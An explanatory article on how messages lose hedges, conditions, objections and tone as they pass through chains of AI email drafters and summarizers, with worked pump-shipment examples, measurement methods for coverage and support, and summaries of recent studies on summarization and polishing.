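# What gets lost when messages pass through chains of AI writers and AI summarizers

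## How messages come to pass through several AI systems

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which a computer system writes, changes or shortens the messages. Today that system is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on a large body of text and generates new text on request. Office software now offers these models for both sending and reading email. An *AI writer* drafts or polishes the message for its sender, and an *AI summarizer* shortens it for its reader. When the output of one system becomes the input of the next, the message passes through a *chain*. Each step that takes in a text and passes on a new version is a *relay*.

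Take an invented but ordinary case. An engineer at a pump manufacturer wants to tell a manager how a test went, and types three bullet points into the drafting tool of the mail program:

- 2 of 40 seals leaked in Tuesday's test
- can probably ship on 14 March, if the retest on the 10th is clean
- I'd rather wait a week, and please don't give the customer a date yet

These bullets are the *source message*, meaning what the sender wrote before any AI system changed it. The AI writer expands them into an email, which the engineer skims and sends. A few colleagues reply. By the time the manager opens the thread, an AI summarizer has put a two-sentence summary at the top. On Friday, an AI assistant compiles the manager's weekly report from that summary and covers the order in one line.

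| Version | Wording | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Source message | The three bullets | Engineer |
| Email, from the AI writer (relay 1) | "Testing went well overall, with 38 of 40 seals performing as expected. We are on track to ship on 14 March, subject to a clean retest on the 10th. It may be worth allowing an extra week, and I would suggest holding off on giving the customer a date." | Engineer, and the manager if the manager scrolls down |
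| Thread summary, from the AI summarizer (relay 2) | "Seal tests went well and the order is on track for 14 March, pending a retest. The customer will get a date later." | Manager |
| Weekly report, from the assistant (relay 3) | "Pump order: shipping 14 March." | Manager, briefly, and the manager's director |

Nobody in this chain sees all four versions. The engineer never sees the last two, so cannot object to them. If the director calls the customer on Monday and promises 14 March, that goes against the engineer's request, which the director had no way of knowing about.

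### Omission, distortion and drift

It helps to split the source message into *elements* that someone can check one at a time: the number of leaking seals, the word "probably", the retest, the wish to wait a week, and the request about the customer.

An *omission* is an element of the source message that is missing from a later version, such as the engineer's wish to wait a week, which the summary of the email leaves out.

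A *distortion* is an element that survives with a different meaning or force. When "can probably ship" became "on track to ship", the date and the retest both survived, but the manager will take the date as firmer than the engineer meant it. This could also be called an omission of the *hedge* (the wording that marks a claim as uncertain), so any count of omissions and distortions depends partly on how finely the person counting divides the message into elements. The test result is a more awkward example. "38 of 40 seals performing as expected" is arithmetically the same as "2 of 40 seals leaked", and a fact-checker would pass it, but a manager who reads the first version is much less likely to call and ask about the seals.

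*Drift* is a systematic change in one direction between what enters a chain and what leaves it, so detecting it requires comparing many messages. Suppose someone compares a year of weekly reports with the engineers' original notes. If the delivery dates in the reports are firmer than the engineers' in nearly every case, the chain drifts. If they are firmer in half the cases and vaguer in the other half, the chain distorts the dates without drifting. Omissions can also cause drift without any distortion. If a chain drops bad news more often than good news, its reports will give too positive an impression even when every sentence in them is true.

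### How common the relays are

A chain like the engineer's can now form without anyone setting it up. On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) announced that two Gmail features would be available to all Workspace users aged 18 or older. Workspace is Google's office suite for companies and schools, and some editions already had the features, as did personal accounts. One feature puts a summary of the key points at the top of long threads. The other, "Help me write", drafts an email from a short prompt or reworks a text the user has started. Both are on by default wherever Gmail's "smart features" setting is on, and Google planned to reach everyone within about 15 days.

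Administrators have limited control over whether employees read email through AI summaries. Alamo (2026), in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*, found from Google's help pages that the smart features are on by default everywhere except the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. Users cannot turn off the summaries without also losing AI-assisted proofreading and the tabs that sort the inbox. An administrator can set a company-wide default, but each employee can override it. Google lists a narrower control, which turns off its Gemini AI only in Gmail, for its two larger enterprise plans and a few education plans. On other plans, an administrator cannot tell from the company's default setting which employees read threads through a summary.

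Outlook has comparable defaults but requires more clicks. In 2025 it added a one-click Summarize button. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot chat now available to summarize emails for more users* (2025), says the button is on by default even for people without a paid licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as long as Copilot chat is pinned to their navigation bar. Drafting help inside the compose window followed in the summer of 2026, on by default for licensed users. Microsoft's *Collaborate with Copilot while drafting email* (2026) gave the end of August as the date for completing the rollout. Also in August, Outlook added a "Wrap up your day" prompt, which has Copilot brief the user on the last eight hours of received and sent mail. Windows Latest's *Microsoft found another way to force Copilot on you in Outlook* (2026) found no switch to disable it. In the Mac's Mail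 program, a short summary appears under every unread email once the user has turned on Apple Intelligence. Apple's guide explains how to show the first lines of the message instead.

Whether a summary is requested or automatic matters a great deal to anyone responsible for a chain. With Outlook's button, the reader decides whether to add a relay. Gmail and Apple Mail add one before the reader does anything, and they show the summary where the sender's opening words used to be. In either case, the sender cannot tell whether a relay has been added.

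The assistant that turns mail into a report is the newest part of the engineer's chain and probably still the rarest. EighTwOne's *Ignite 2026 Digest* (2026), a blogger's notes on Microsoft's November conference, describes a demonstration in which a user asks in plain language for an automation that watches for email from a chosen colleague, interprets each message and updates a project tracker when appropriate. The notes give no release date for this feature. Microsoft also presented Autopilot, a persistent assistant with its own mailbox and calendar, and began offering it to a first group of customers that week. People can delegate work to it by email. With tools like these, the second and third relays can run without anyone reading the text in between.

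A default setting shows that a feature is available, but not how much people use it. The best figures on use are more than a year old. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025 and found that writing was the most common use at work. It made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, according to a passage of the paper quoted in National Review. For people in management and business jobs the share was 52%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Becomes Creative Partner For Marketers, Study Finds*. "Writing" here includes editing, translating and summarizing as well as drafting emails and documents, so the 40% combines work for senders with work for readers. About two-thirds of all writing requests, at work or elsewhere, asked ChatGPT to modify text that the user supplied. In those cases a full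 original exists, so it is possible to check what the AI changed.

Some executives use AI both to write messages and to read them. *Hachette's CEO says AI shortcuts are creating a 'worse C-suite'* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by General Assembly and the coaching firm EZRA in which 68% of US and UK leaders used AI to summarize documents and 58% used it to draft emails. If both percentages come from the same respondents, at least 26% did both. Birchall also reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, uses AI to help write almost every high-stakes email, and that Satya Nadella, who runs LinkedIn's parent company, Microsoft, relies on AI agents to digest incoming mail. An email from Roslansky to Nadella could easily pass through two AI systems without either man thinking of it as a chain.

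None of these figures counts the messages that go through both an AI writer and an AI summarizer. The number is probably large and growing, but this is an inference from the defaults.

### Retelling and reporting before AI

People have always shortened and reworded messages. "We've had junior people doing news summaries since the beginning of time," a former Senate speechwriter told Birchall. Psychologists and organization theorists worked out much of what goes wrong when they do, decades before language models existed.

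The psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in *Remembering* (1932), had one person read a story and write it down from memory, then gave that version to a second person to do the same, and so on. One story, the Native American tale "The War of the Ghosts", was strange to the English readers. It came out much shorter, and what remained had become more English. Canoes became boats, and the ghosts gradually disappeared from the plot.

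In experiments that Gordon Allport and Leo Postman described in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), one participant described a picture aloud to a second, who had not seen it and who repeated the description to a third, and so on. After five or six retellings, about 70% of the details were gone. One picture showed a white man holding a razor and arguing with a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, a participant at some point said that the Black man was holding the razor. The participants shared a stereotype, and their retellings changed to fit it.

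Allport and Postman's participants had to rely on memory, while a language model has the whole email in its input at each relay, so the 70% figure doesn't predict how much a chain of AI systems will lose. A model loses details because someone asked for only two sentences, or because of its habits of phrasing.

People in offices also draw conclusions, which people in the laboratory chains did not. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called it *uncertainty absorption* when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The recipient can hardly judge whether the inference is sound and has to trust the person who drew it. March and Simon saw that this gives that person a good deal of power, but they did not think an organization could do without uncertainty absorption, since nobody at the top can read everything.

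"Pump order: shipping 14 March" is uncertainty absorption in this sense. In March and Simon's organization, however, a person had looked at the evidence, and the director could ask that person how sure the date was. In the engineer's chain, the manager signed off a report on the basis of a summary and may never have read about the two leaking seals. The email itself is still in the mailbox, whereas most conversations in 1958 left no record. But the thread summary may be gone, since according to Microsoft's notice about the Summarize button, the company does not permanently retain a summary unless the user saves it. Someone who later wants to know what the manager saw may therefore be unable to find out.

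The economist Oliver Williamson gave a formula for losses of this kind in "Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size" (1967). He assumed that each layer of a hierarchy carries out only a fraction α of what the layer above intends, so the share that survives *k* handovers is α^*k*. If α is 0.9, 73% survives three handovers and 53% survives six. Williamson used this to explain why firms cannot grow without limit, because at some point the loss of control from adding another layer outweighs what the extra staff contribute.

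The formula is a useful but crude first guess for a chain of AI systems, because it treats all content as equally likely to be lost or changed. In the engineer's case, the date survived every relay unchanged, but the count of leaking seals disappeared at the second, and the ban on giving the customer a date became a vague promise to give one later. An average of 73% would not be reassuring if the missing 27% were always the warnings.

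### The same model at several relays

People who pass on a message have different habits, so if one manager rounds up and the next is a worrier, the second takes away some of what the first added. A chain of AI systems may lack this variety. Gemini both drafts and summarizes emails in Gmail, and Copilot does both in Outlook, though either company may use different versions of its model for the two features.

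Suppose each relay shifts the apparent certainty of a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, by a fixed lean *b* plus a random error of typical size *s*. After *n* relays, the lean adds up to *n* × *b*, but the random errors partly cancel and grow only to about *s* × √*n*. If *b* and *s* are both 5 points, three relays produce a lean of 15 points and a random error of about 9. A director who reads a hundred reports relayed this way can average the random error down to less than 1 point, but the lean stays at 15 however many reports the director reads.

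The model is too simple in at least one way. A relay cannot remove a hedge that an earlier relay has already removed, so the lean need not keep growing. Experiments with long chains of language models offer some evidence of how far the lean goes.

There is already evidence that the errors tend to go in one direction. In *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote an argument for one of five assigned positions on a debate topic, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A second call to the same model, with no access to the first, then read the argument and was asked to identify the position. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, "Agree strongly" came back unchanged 99.6% of the time and plain "Agree" less than 15% of the time. Random errors should have affected mild and strong positions about equally. One of the main patterns across the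 models was that mild positions came back as strong ones on the same side.

People can share a bias too, as the razor in the subway picture shows, so AI chains differ from human chains in degree. But a single habit of a model can now affect every email in a company on the same day. This uniformity also makes a bias easier to correct once someone has found it, since one changed instruction to the model can apply to all the messages, whereas a company would have to retrain its managers one at a time.

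Using an AI writer from one company and an AI summarizer from another may not make their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and eight of them preserved one of the two mild positions least well.

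## Measuring what a message has lost

Liu and colleagues could tell when a position had shifted because they had assigned it themselves. An ordinary email comes with no such answer key, so anyone who wants to measure what a chain does to it has to make one:

1. Save the source message exactly as the sender wrote it.
2. List its elements before reading any later version.
3. Mark each element as kept, changed or missing in the later version.
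4. Give more weight to the elements that the reader's decision depends on.

Even a careful human summary cannot replace the source message in step 1. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took 98 reference notes of medical consultations from two collections, which researchers use as answer keys, and compared them with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the larger collection, but some notes had also turned a guess ("i think you've got a little contusion") into a diagnosis.

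The previous version is also no substitute for the original when measuring what a message has lost. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a small model repeatedly translate a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry. In the tenth version a bus received the fine, and in the hundredth a small car received compensation. Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might have accepted most of the changes.

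### A worked example

Take this invented message about a pump:

> The pump passed 11 of 12 tests. It failed at 80 °C. That may be a sensor fault, but I doubt it. Shipping is set for 3 March. Priya and I object. Do not ship until the hot test is repeated. Omar can approve an exception.

An AI summarizer turns it into this:

> The pump passed 11 of 12 tests; the one failure may be a sensor fault. The shipping date is 3 March.

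The reader has to decide whether to ship on 3 March. In the weights below, elements that bear directly on that decision get 3 points and the rest get 1.

| Element of the source message | In the summary | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The pump passed 11 of 12 tests | Kept | 1 |
| The failure was at 80 °C | Missing | 1 |
| It may be a sensor fault | Kept | 1 |
| The sender doubts that | Missing | 1 |
| Shipping is set for 3 March | Kept | 3 |
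| Priya and the sender object | Missing | 3 |
| Do not ship until the hot test is repeated | Missing | 3 |
| Omar can approve an exception | Missing | 3 |

Three of the eight elements remain in full, so retention is 38%. Weighted retention is 5 out of 16 points, or 31%.

A different summary of about the same length reads, "Shipping is set for 3 March, but only after a repeat of the hot test, unless Omar approves an exception." It also keeps three of the eight elements, but its weighted retention is 9 out of 16, or 56%, and a manager who reads it will not ship too early.

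*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a stricter test that needs no weights. A planner can safely act on its reports if at least one action is correct in all the situations that fit those reports. The first summary fails because it fits both a message that bans shipping and one that doesn't, and "ship on 3 March" is wrong in the first case and may be right in the second. A cautious manager could ask, but nothing in the summary suggests a reason to.

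The percentages depend on how finely one divides the message, as with the engineer's bullets. Counting Priya's objection and the sender's separately gives 3 out of 9, or 33%. This matters little if the same list is used for every version of the message, but it makes percentages from different messages hard to compare. The table also treats each element separately. "May be a sensor fault" counts as kept because the wording survived, but without "but I doubt it" the reader will take the sensor explanation more seriously than the sender does.

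Weighting details by importance requires a written rule. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details without a written rubric, the grades agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, the kappa was 0.66, but this was for a different pair of models and a different set of details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

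### Why the list has to come first

Asking a second AI system, usually called a judge, whether the summary left out anything important is a poor substitute for the list, because judges often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight judges on pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. All eight had to check that the transcript supported the note, and four also had to check whether anything important was missing. When the error was an added or altered statement, the eight ranked the flawed copy below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, even the four that were checking for omissions did so only 54% to 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

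Omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because they leave no text to check against the source. The difficulty is also partly due to the models themselves. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both the original and the shortened text, and they still did poorly at identifying the deleted parts, a task that simple rules can solve.

Fox and colleagues got better results by first listing the facts in the transcript, without looking at the note, and then checking the note for each fact. This caught 25% of the notes with an omission and raised a false alarm on 3% of the sound ones. A single long prompt that told the model to do both steps caught 37%, with 6% false alarms. The best of the eight judges that gave a score caught 8%, also with about 6% false alarms. The comparison slightly favors the long prompt, because it ran with a large budget for reasoning and the eight judges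 had none. The best method still missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. For messages where losing a condition could do serious harm, a person should still check the list.

### Support and coverage

Every statement in the first pump summary is true to the source. A fact-checker would approve it, even though it leaves out the ban on shipping. The check that it passes is one of *support*, and the check that it fails is one of *coverage*:

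- support = statements in the summary that the source backs up ÷ all statements in the summary
- coverage = elements of the source message that the summary keeps ÷ all elements of the source message

The summary has 100% support and 38% coverage. Coverage is retention measured at one point in the chain. The one-line summary "Shipping is set for 3 March" would also have 100% support, but 13% coverage.

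The most influential way to compute support comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and check each against a trusted source. For a text *y* with the set of atomic facts *A*, the score is

f(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*a* is supported], summed over every fact *a* in *A*,

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. They used it on biographies written by language models, with Wikipedia as the source, and ChatGPT scored 58%. Every fact has equal weight. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts, and they left the measurement of missing facts to later work. This matters for reading other studies. Mohamed and colleagues scored each translated version with FActScore against the original, which penalizes the bus but not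 a detail that quietly disappears.

Measuring coverage takes the same steps in reverse, splitting the source into facts and looking for each one in the summary. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) does this for the main arguments in court opinions and scientific articles, and marks missing facts separately from facts that the summary gets wrong. On 87 summaries of legal opinions, its score correlated with the ratings of two legal experts at 0.59, compared with 0.55 for FActScore run in reverse and 0.54 for ROUGE-1, an old measure that just counts shared words. These differences are small for 87 summaries, so the stronger reason to list facts is that the list shows which ones are missing.

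*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) measured both support and coverage in summaries of phone calls in four languages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, summarized each call three times: from a human translation into English, from a machine translation, and from a machine translation of an error-ridden automatic transcript. Between the human translation and the automatic transcript, coverage fell by nearly half, but support stayed above 90% because the model wrote vaguer statements that were hard to get wrong. Measuring only support would have shown almost no change.

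The 90% is probably too high. In a separate test on labelled conversations, the fact-checking program that Sung and colleagues used accepted about 60% of the statements that human annotators had marked as not following from the conversation. Some of the annotators' labels were doubtful, but the program's typical mistakes included confusing who had done what. In a message like the one about the pump, it could wrongly accept "Omar objects".

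### Why similarity scores miss it

Many automated checks compare whole texts instead of splitting them. They use an *embedding* model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar lists. If **u** and **v** are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is **u**·**v** / (|**u**| |**v**|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The check passes if this similarity is above some cutoff.

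The score depends heavily on topic and wording, and changing only a few words can matter a lot to the reader. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a working system's check for rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check was set to flag any rewrite with a similarity below 0.60, but it flagged none of the 56 meaning-breaking rewrites Frias gave it. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same condition, had a similarity of 0.96. Changing "must" to "should" was among the changes the check handled worst. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing the hedge "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating the sentence gave 0.98.

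Faithful rewording, however, lowers the score. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared more than 8,000 short texts with two variants each: a near-copy with one wrong fact, and a much wordier rewrite with all the facts intact. The embedding model rated the wrong near-copy as closer to the original in 99.6% of cases. Retraining the model for this task reduced that to 71%, but the retrained model was poor at judging summaries, probably because it penalized them for leaving anything out.

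Embeddings capture some meaning. Frias found that the best models could often tell a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared the same number of words with the original. In real traffic, the number of shared words varies, and no single similarity cutoff separated reversals from paraphrases.

Similarity scores can also understate the loss when an omission is short but important. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests whether a score falls in proportion to the amount of text removed. A measure that met this standard perfectly would still be of little use for the pump message, because removing "Priya and I object" cuts only 4 of about 45 words and would lower the score only slightly.

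*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, say from 80 °C to 60 °C, and uses a language model to calculate how much less probable the unchanged summary becomes. If the summary never mentioned the temperature, the probability should hardly change. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method correctly identified the less complete summary 76% to 83% of the time, while an embedding-based check performed at chance. Correcting for the effect of rewording lowered the figure to about 60%, so the method does not yet replace a list.

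### What a later relay cannot restore

Suppose the next relay receives the first pump summary and nothing else. However capable the model is, it cannot recover the ban on shipping. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. Call the source message *S*, the version after the first relay *V₁* and the version after the second *V₂*. If the second relay sees only *V₁*, then

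I(*S*; *V₂*) ≤ I(*S*; *V₁*).

Here I(*S*; *V*) is the mutual information, which measures how much reading *V* reduces one's uncertainty about *S*. In words, processing a version further can preserve or destroy information about the source message but cannot add any. For example, if a second engineer's message contains no ban but its summary is identical to the first engineer's, the next relay gets the same input in both cases, so nothing it writes can depend on whether there was a ban. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it this way: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

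The inequality no longer applies once a relay can see something besides the previous version, such as the original thread. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, passed arithmetic problems through four AI agents in a row and planted a wrong number in the first agent's output. One of the models they tested kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when each later agent saw only its predecessor's output, and 69% when the later agents could also see the original problem.

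The inequality also does not account for how well a reader uses the information in a message. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to argue that one model with all the material should do at least as well as several that pass messages to each other, but they add that this assumes the model makes full use of the material. A manager with 200 unread emails does not make full use of them, and may learn more from a summary of each.

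A model may seem to restore a missing fact by guessing it correctly from general knowledge. A relay that reads about one failed test might add "subject to a retest", because companies often retest. For the pump message that would be roughly right, and a person marking elements might count the condition as restored. But the relay would have added the same words to the second engineer's message, where they would be false. Names, dates and objections are harder to guess, and the summary contains no sign that Priya objects. The model that does the marking can guess too, which is why Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, filled test messages with invented values that it could not know from elsewhere.

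### From one relay to five

If every relay keeps 90% of the elements it receives, and each element has the same chance of surviving regardless of what happened to it earlier, Williamson's formula gives about 59% of the elements left after five relays (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If a decision needs four elements, and those four disappear independently of each other, all of them arrive only about 12% of the time (0.59⁴).

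There are good reasons to doubt that losses at each relay are independent. An element that survived one summary probably has features that will help it survive the next, especially if the same model writes both. In the extreme case, the first relay removes everything the model tends to remove, and retention stays at 90% from then on. Zeng found something close to this with a small model, which kept 80% of the facts when it first put a message into a fixed format and then lost only about 5 more percentage points over five further relays, leaving about 75%. Six independent losses of 20% would have left 26%. Losses can also be larger than the estimate, since a relay that has to fit a week's work into one line per order will drop far more than 10%. Elements can also disappear together. For example, Omar's power to approve an exception makes little sense once the ban is gone.

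A researcher can test the assumption on a real chain by checking the same list of elements after every relay. The next step is to calculate what share of the elements that reached each relay were still there in its output, separately for figures, hedges, objections and conditions. If the shares are about equal, the formula gives a fair estimate. If 98% of figures survive but 60% of objections do, each kind of element needs its own estimate.

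## What AI writers change before a message is sent

AI writers usually leave numbers unchanged. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) covers 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. Every version kept all the numerals in at least half of its rewrites, although this count includes abstracts that had no numerals to begin with.

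Other facts mostly survive too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) asked models to rewrite consumer complaints in different styles while keeping every fact. Two AI auditors compared some of the rewrites with the originals. One found that 3.3% of them contained a factual change that could affect the outcome, and the other found 11.7%.

The sender's tone is more fragile, and a fact-checker would not notice its loss.

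### Polishing as a channel

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) treats the AI writer as a communication channel. A sender in some state, such as fury, writes a message. The AI writer rewrites it, and a reader infers the sender's state from the new version.

The researchers collected about 34,000 English texts, including tweets, online comments and requests, that people had already labeled. Six of the labels were social signals: emotion intensity, politeness, toxicity (roughly, hostile or insulting language), irony, empathy and distress. The other two, sentiment and topic, were controls, because polishing shouldn't affect them. The researchers then gave each message to four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

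The main readers were also models, which Chen and Chen had trained to predict the human labels from the original wording. A general language model without that training served as a second reader. As a further control, Chen and Chen translated every message into German and back to reword it without trying to improve it.

For the graded signals, they calculated retention like this:

retention = correlation between the reader's scores for the polished messages and the human ratings ÷ the same correlation for the original messages

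The correlation between the reader's toxicity ranking and people's was 0.830 on the original comments, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.345 after Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, polished them, so Llama kept 42% of the toxicity signal. It kept 67% of the politeness signal, 86% of distress, 93% of emotion intensity and at least 95% of every other signal. Back-translation kept at least 89% of every signal. It changed fewer words than Llama did (21% against 36%), but that can't fully explain such a large difference in toxicity.

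Across 14 conditions, which combined different models and requests and included back-translation, retention fell roughly in proportion to the share of words changed. For every 10% of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than one point each for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic.

Hostility disappears first because polishing removes swearing and repeated punctuation, which readers use to recognize a hostile writer. Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation, such as "!!!", from 84%. A style guide would recommend both deletions.

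Polishing distorts the most hostile comments most. Chen and Chen compare it to an audio compressor, which turns down the loud passages of a recording and leaves the quiet ones nearly unchanged. After Llama's polishing, the reader scored the most toxic fifth of comments 1.88 standard deviations lower, and the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower. In one pair of comments, people had rated the first 0.17 for toxicity and the second 0.89. The reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93 but the polished versions 0.04 and 0.01, so the openly hostile writer seemed milder than the other.

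Distress changed in a different way. The calmest messages came out sounding 0.61 standard deviations more distressed, and the most distressed ones 0.27 more. Average distress rose, and the difference between calm and distressed writers shrank.

### Shift and collapse

If polishing made every comment sound exactly three points milder on a ten-point scale, a reader who knew this could add the three points back. Chen and Chen call this kind of loss a *shift*. They call it a *collapse* when a mild comment and a furious one come out as the same sentence, so that no reader can tell from that sentence which writer was furious. A collapse is an example of the data-processing inequality within a single relay.

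To separate the two, they retrained the reader on polished messages, paired with the human ratings of the originals, and tested it on other polished messages. Whatever the retrained reader regained must have been shift. For toxicity, the correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, still well below the original 0.830:

(0.533 − 0.345) ÷ (0.830 − 0.345) ≈ 39%

Retraining recovered 54% of the loss for politeness. Chen and Chen also told the general language model that an AI had polished the message and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. This recovered only 6% of the model's toxicity loss.

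The other 61% is better read as an upper limit on the collapse, because a larger reader, or one with more than 4,000 training messages, might regain more. For back-translated comments, retraining recovered only 4% of the small toxicity loss, while the language model recovered 78% of its own loss once it was told about the rewording. One reader's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. Still, retraining is the obvious remedy for an organization that filters messages automatically, and in this test it left most of the problem in place.

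Chen and Chen also simulated a reader who ranks a pool of senders to find the most hostile tenth, as a moderator or complaints team might. Half of the senders, chosen at random, polished their messages with Llama. The reader found 73% of the hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished their messages. A standard score for ranking quality fell only from 0.89 to 0.85, so a team monitoring only this score could easily miss the problem. The simulated reader was trained only on unpolished text, and retraining would probably improve its results.

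### What the sender asks for

The 42% for toxicity comes from the most destructive of the four models under the generic request. Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model, kept 94% or more of every social signal when it received the same request, mainly because it changed only a tenth of the words. Chen and Chen tried three other requests as well:

| Model and request | Words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Distress kept |
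|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish but preserve tone | 2% | 100% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish but preserve tone | 37% | 64% | 74% | 82% |
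| Llama-3.1-8B, more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 78% |

(A value above 100% means that the reader ranked the polished messages slightly better than the originals.)

Asking Qwen3-14B to preserve the tone worked, but only because the model then changed very little, even fewer words than when it was correcting grammar. With the same instruction, Llama rewrote as much as before and kept more of the toxicity signal, though still less than two-thirds of it. Asking for a "more professional" message, probably a common request in an office, gave the worst results for both models.

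Based on the table, it makes sense for someone who runs a chain to offer grammar correction by default and to test the actual model before offering anything stronger. Chen and Chen did not test the proprietary models behind Gmail or Outlook, which may not behave like Qwen3-14B or Llama.

### When the anger is the message

A technician who has already reported a broken machine guard twice might write, "FIX THE DAMN GUARD before someone loses a hand!!" An AI writer might turn this into "Could you please look into the guard when you have a moment? It may pose a safety risk." The request and the danger are still there, but much of the urgency is gone. A supervisor with forty messages to answer would have dealt with the first version at once, but may leave the second for a few days.

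Chen and Chen's results support this worry only in part. Hostility and rudeness were preserved least. Emotion intensity and distress were preserved much better, so a technician's anger may well get through if the message says "I am furious about this", but may not if it relies on capitals and swearing. The messages they studied also came from public websites and research collections, where people write differently than they do to a supervisor.

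Human readers notice a change too, although a smaller one. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions, both alone and with one of three leading AI models of 2025. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On a 100-point scale, writers seemed 3.7 points less angry, 9.6 points more optimistic and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. Those who had seemed least confident without AI gained about 18 points in confidence, while those who had seemed most confident gained less than 3. This can make it much harder for a manager to tell which of two engineers has doubts.

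A good argument for taking the hostility out of a complaint is that people find it easy to dismiss an angry one. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) studied more than 1.1 million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After the release of ChatGPT, financial firms granted some form of relief in 49.3% of the cases where the complaint was probably AI-written, and in 39.9% of the others. Because people who use AI may differ from those who don't, Shin and colleagues used differences between zip codes in internet access and home language to isolate the effect of the AI itself, and estimated that it raised the rate of relief by 6.9 percentage points. In experiments with 1,010 participants, clearer and more professional versions of a complaint also did better when the facts were the same.

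These results show that AI editing can help a sender, but they do not show that removing hostility helps, because clarity, coherence and professional tone changed at the same time. The advantage may shrink when an AI system decides the complaint. In Priest's tests of three such systems, changes to relevant facts affected the decision at least 49 times as much as differences in writing style associated with age, education or social class.

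The effect of removing anger from a message also depends on the reader's task. A claims handler deciding whether a bank charged a fee wrongly doesn't need to know how angry the customer is. But the anger is useful evidence for the technician's supervisor, who has to decide what to fix first.

### Changed conclusions

AI writers can also change what the sender concludes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of those 55 let it write much of the text. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may be more willing to let it write for them.

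Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance instead made political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme. The results may differ because their AI models always received the writer's own position, as a rating, bullet points or a paragraph, and then argued for it. A model given only a question about money and happiness may well produce a balanced essay.

AI models can change a writer's meaning even when asked for only small edits. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, under instructions that ranged from "grammar" and "minimal edits" to full expansion. Even the minimal edits removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. One grammar edit reversed a student's argument by changing "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and it also removed the student's "perhaps".

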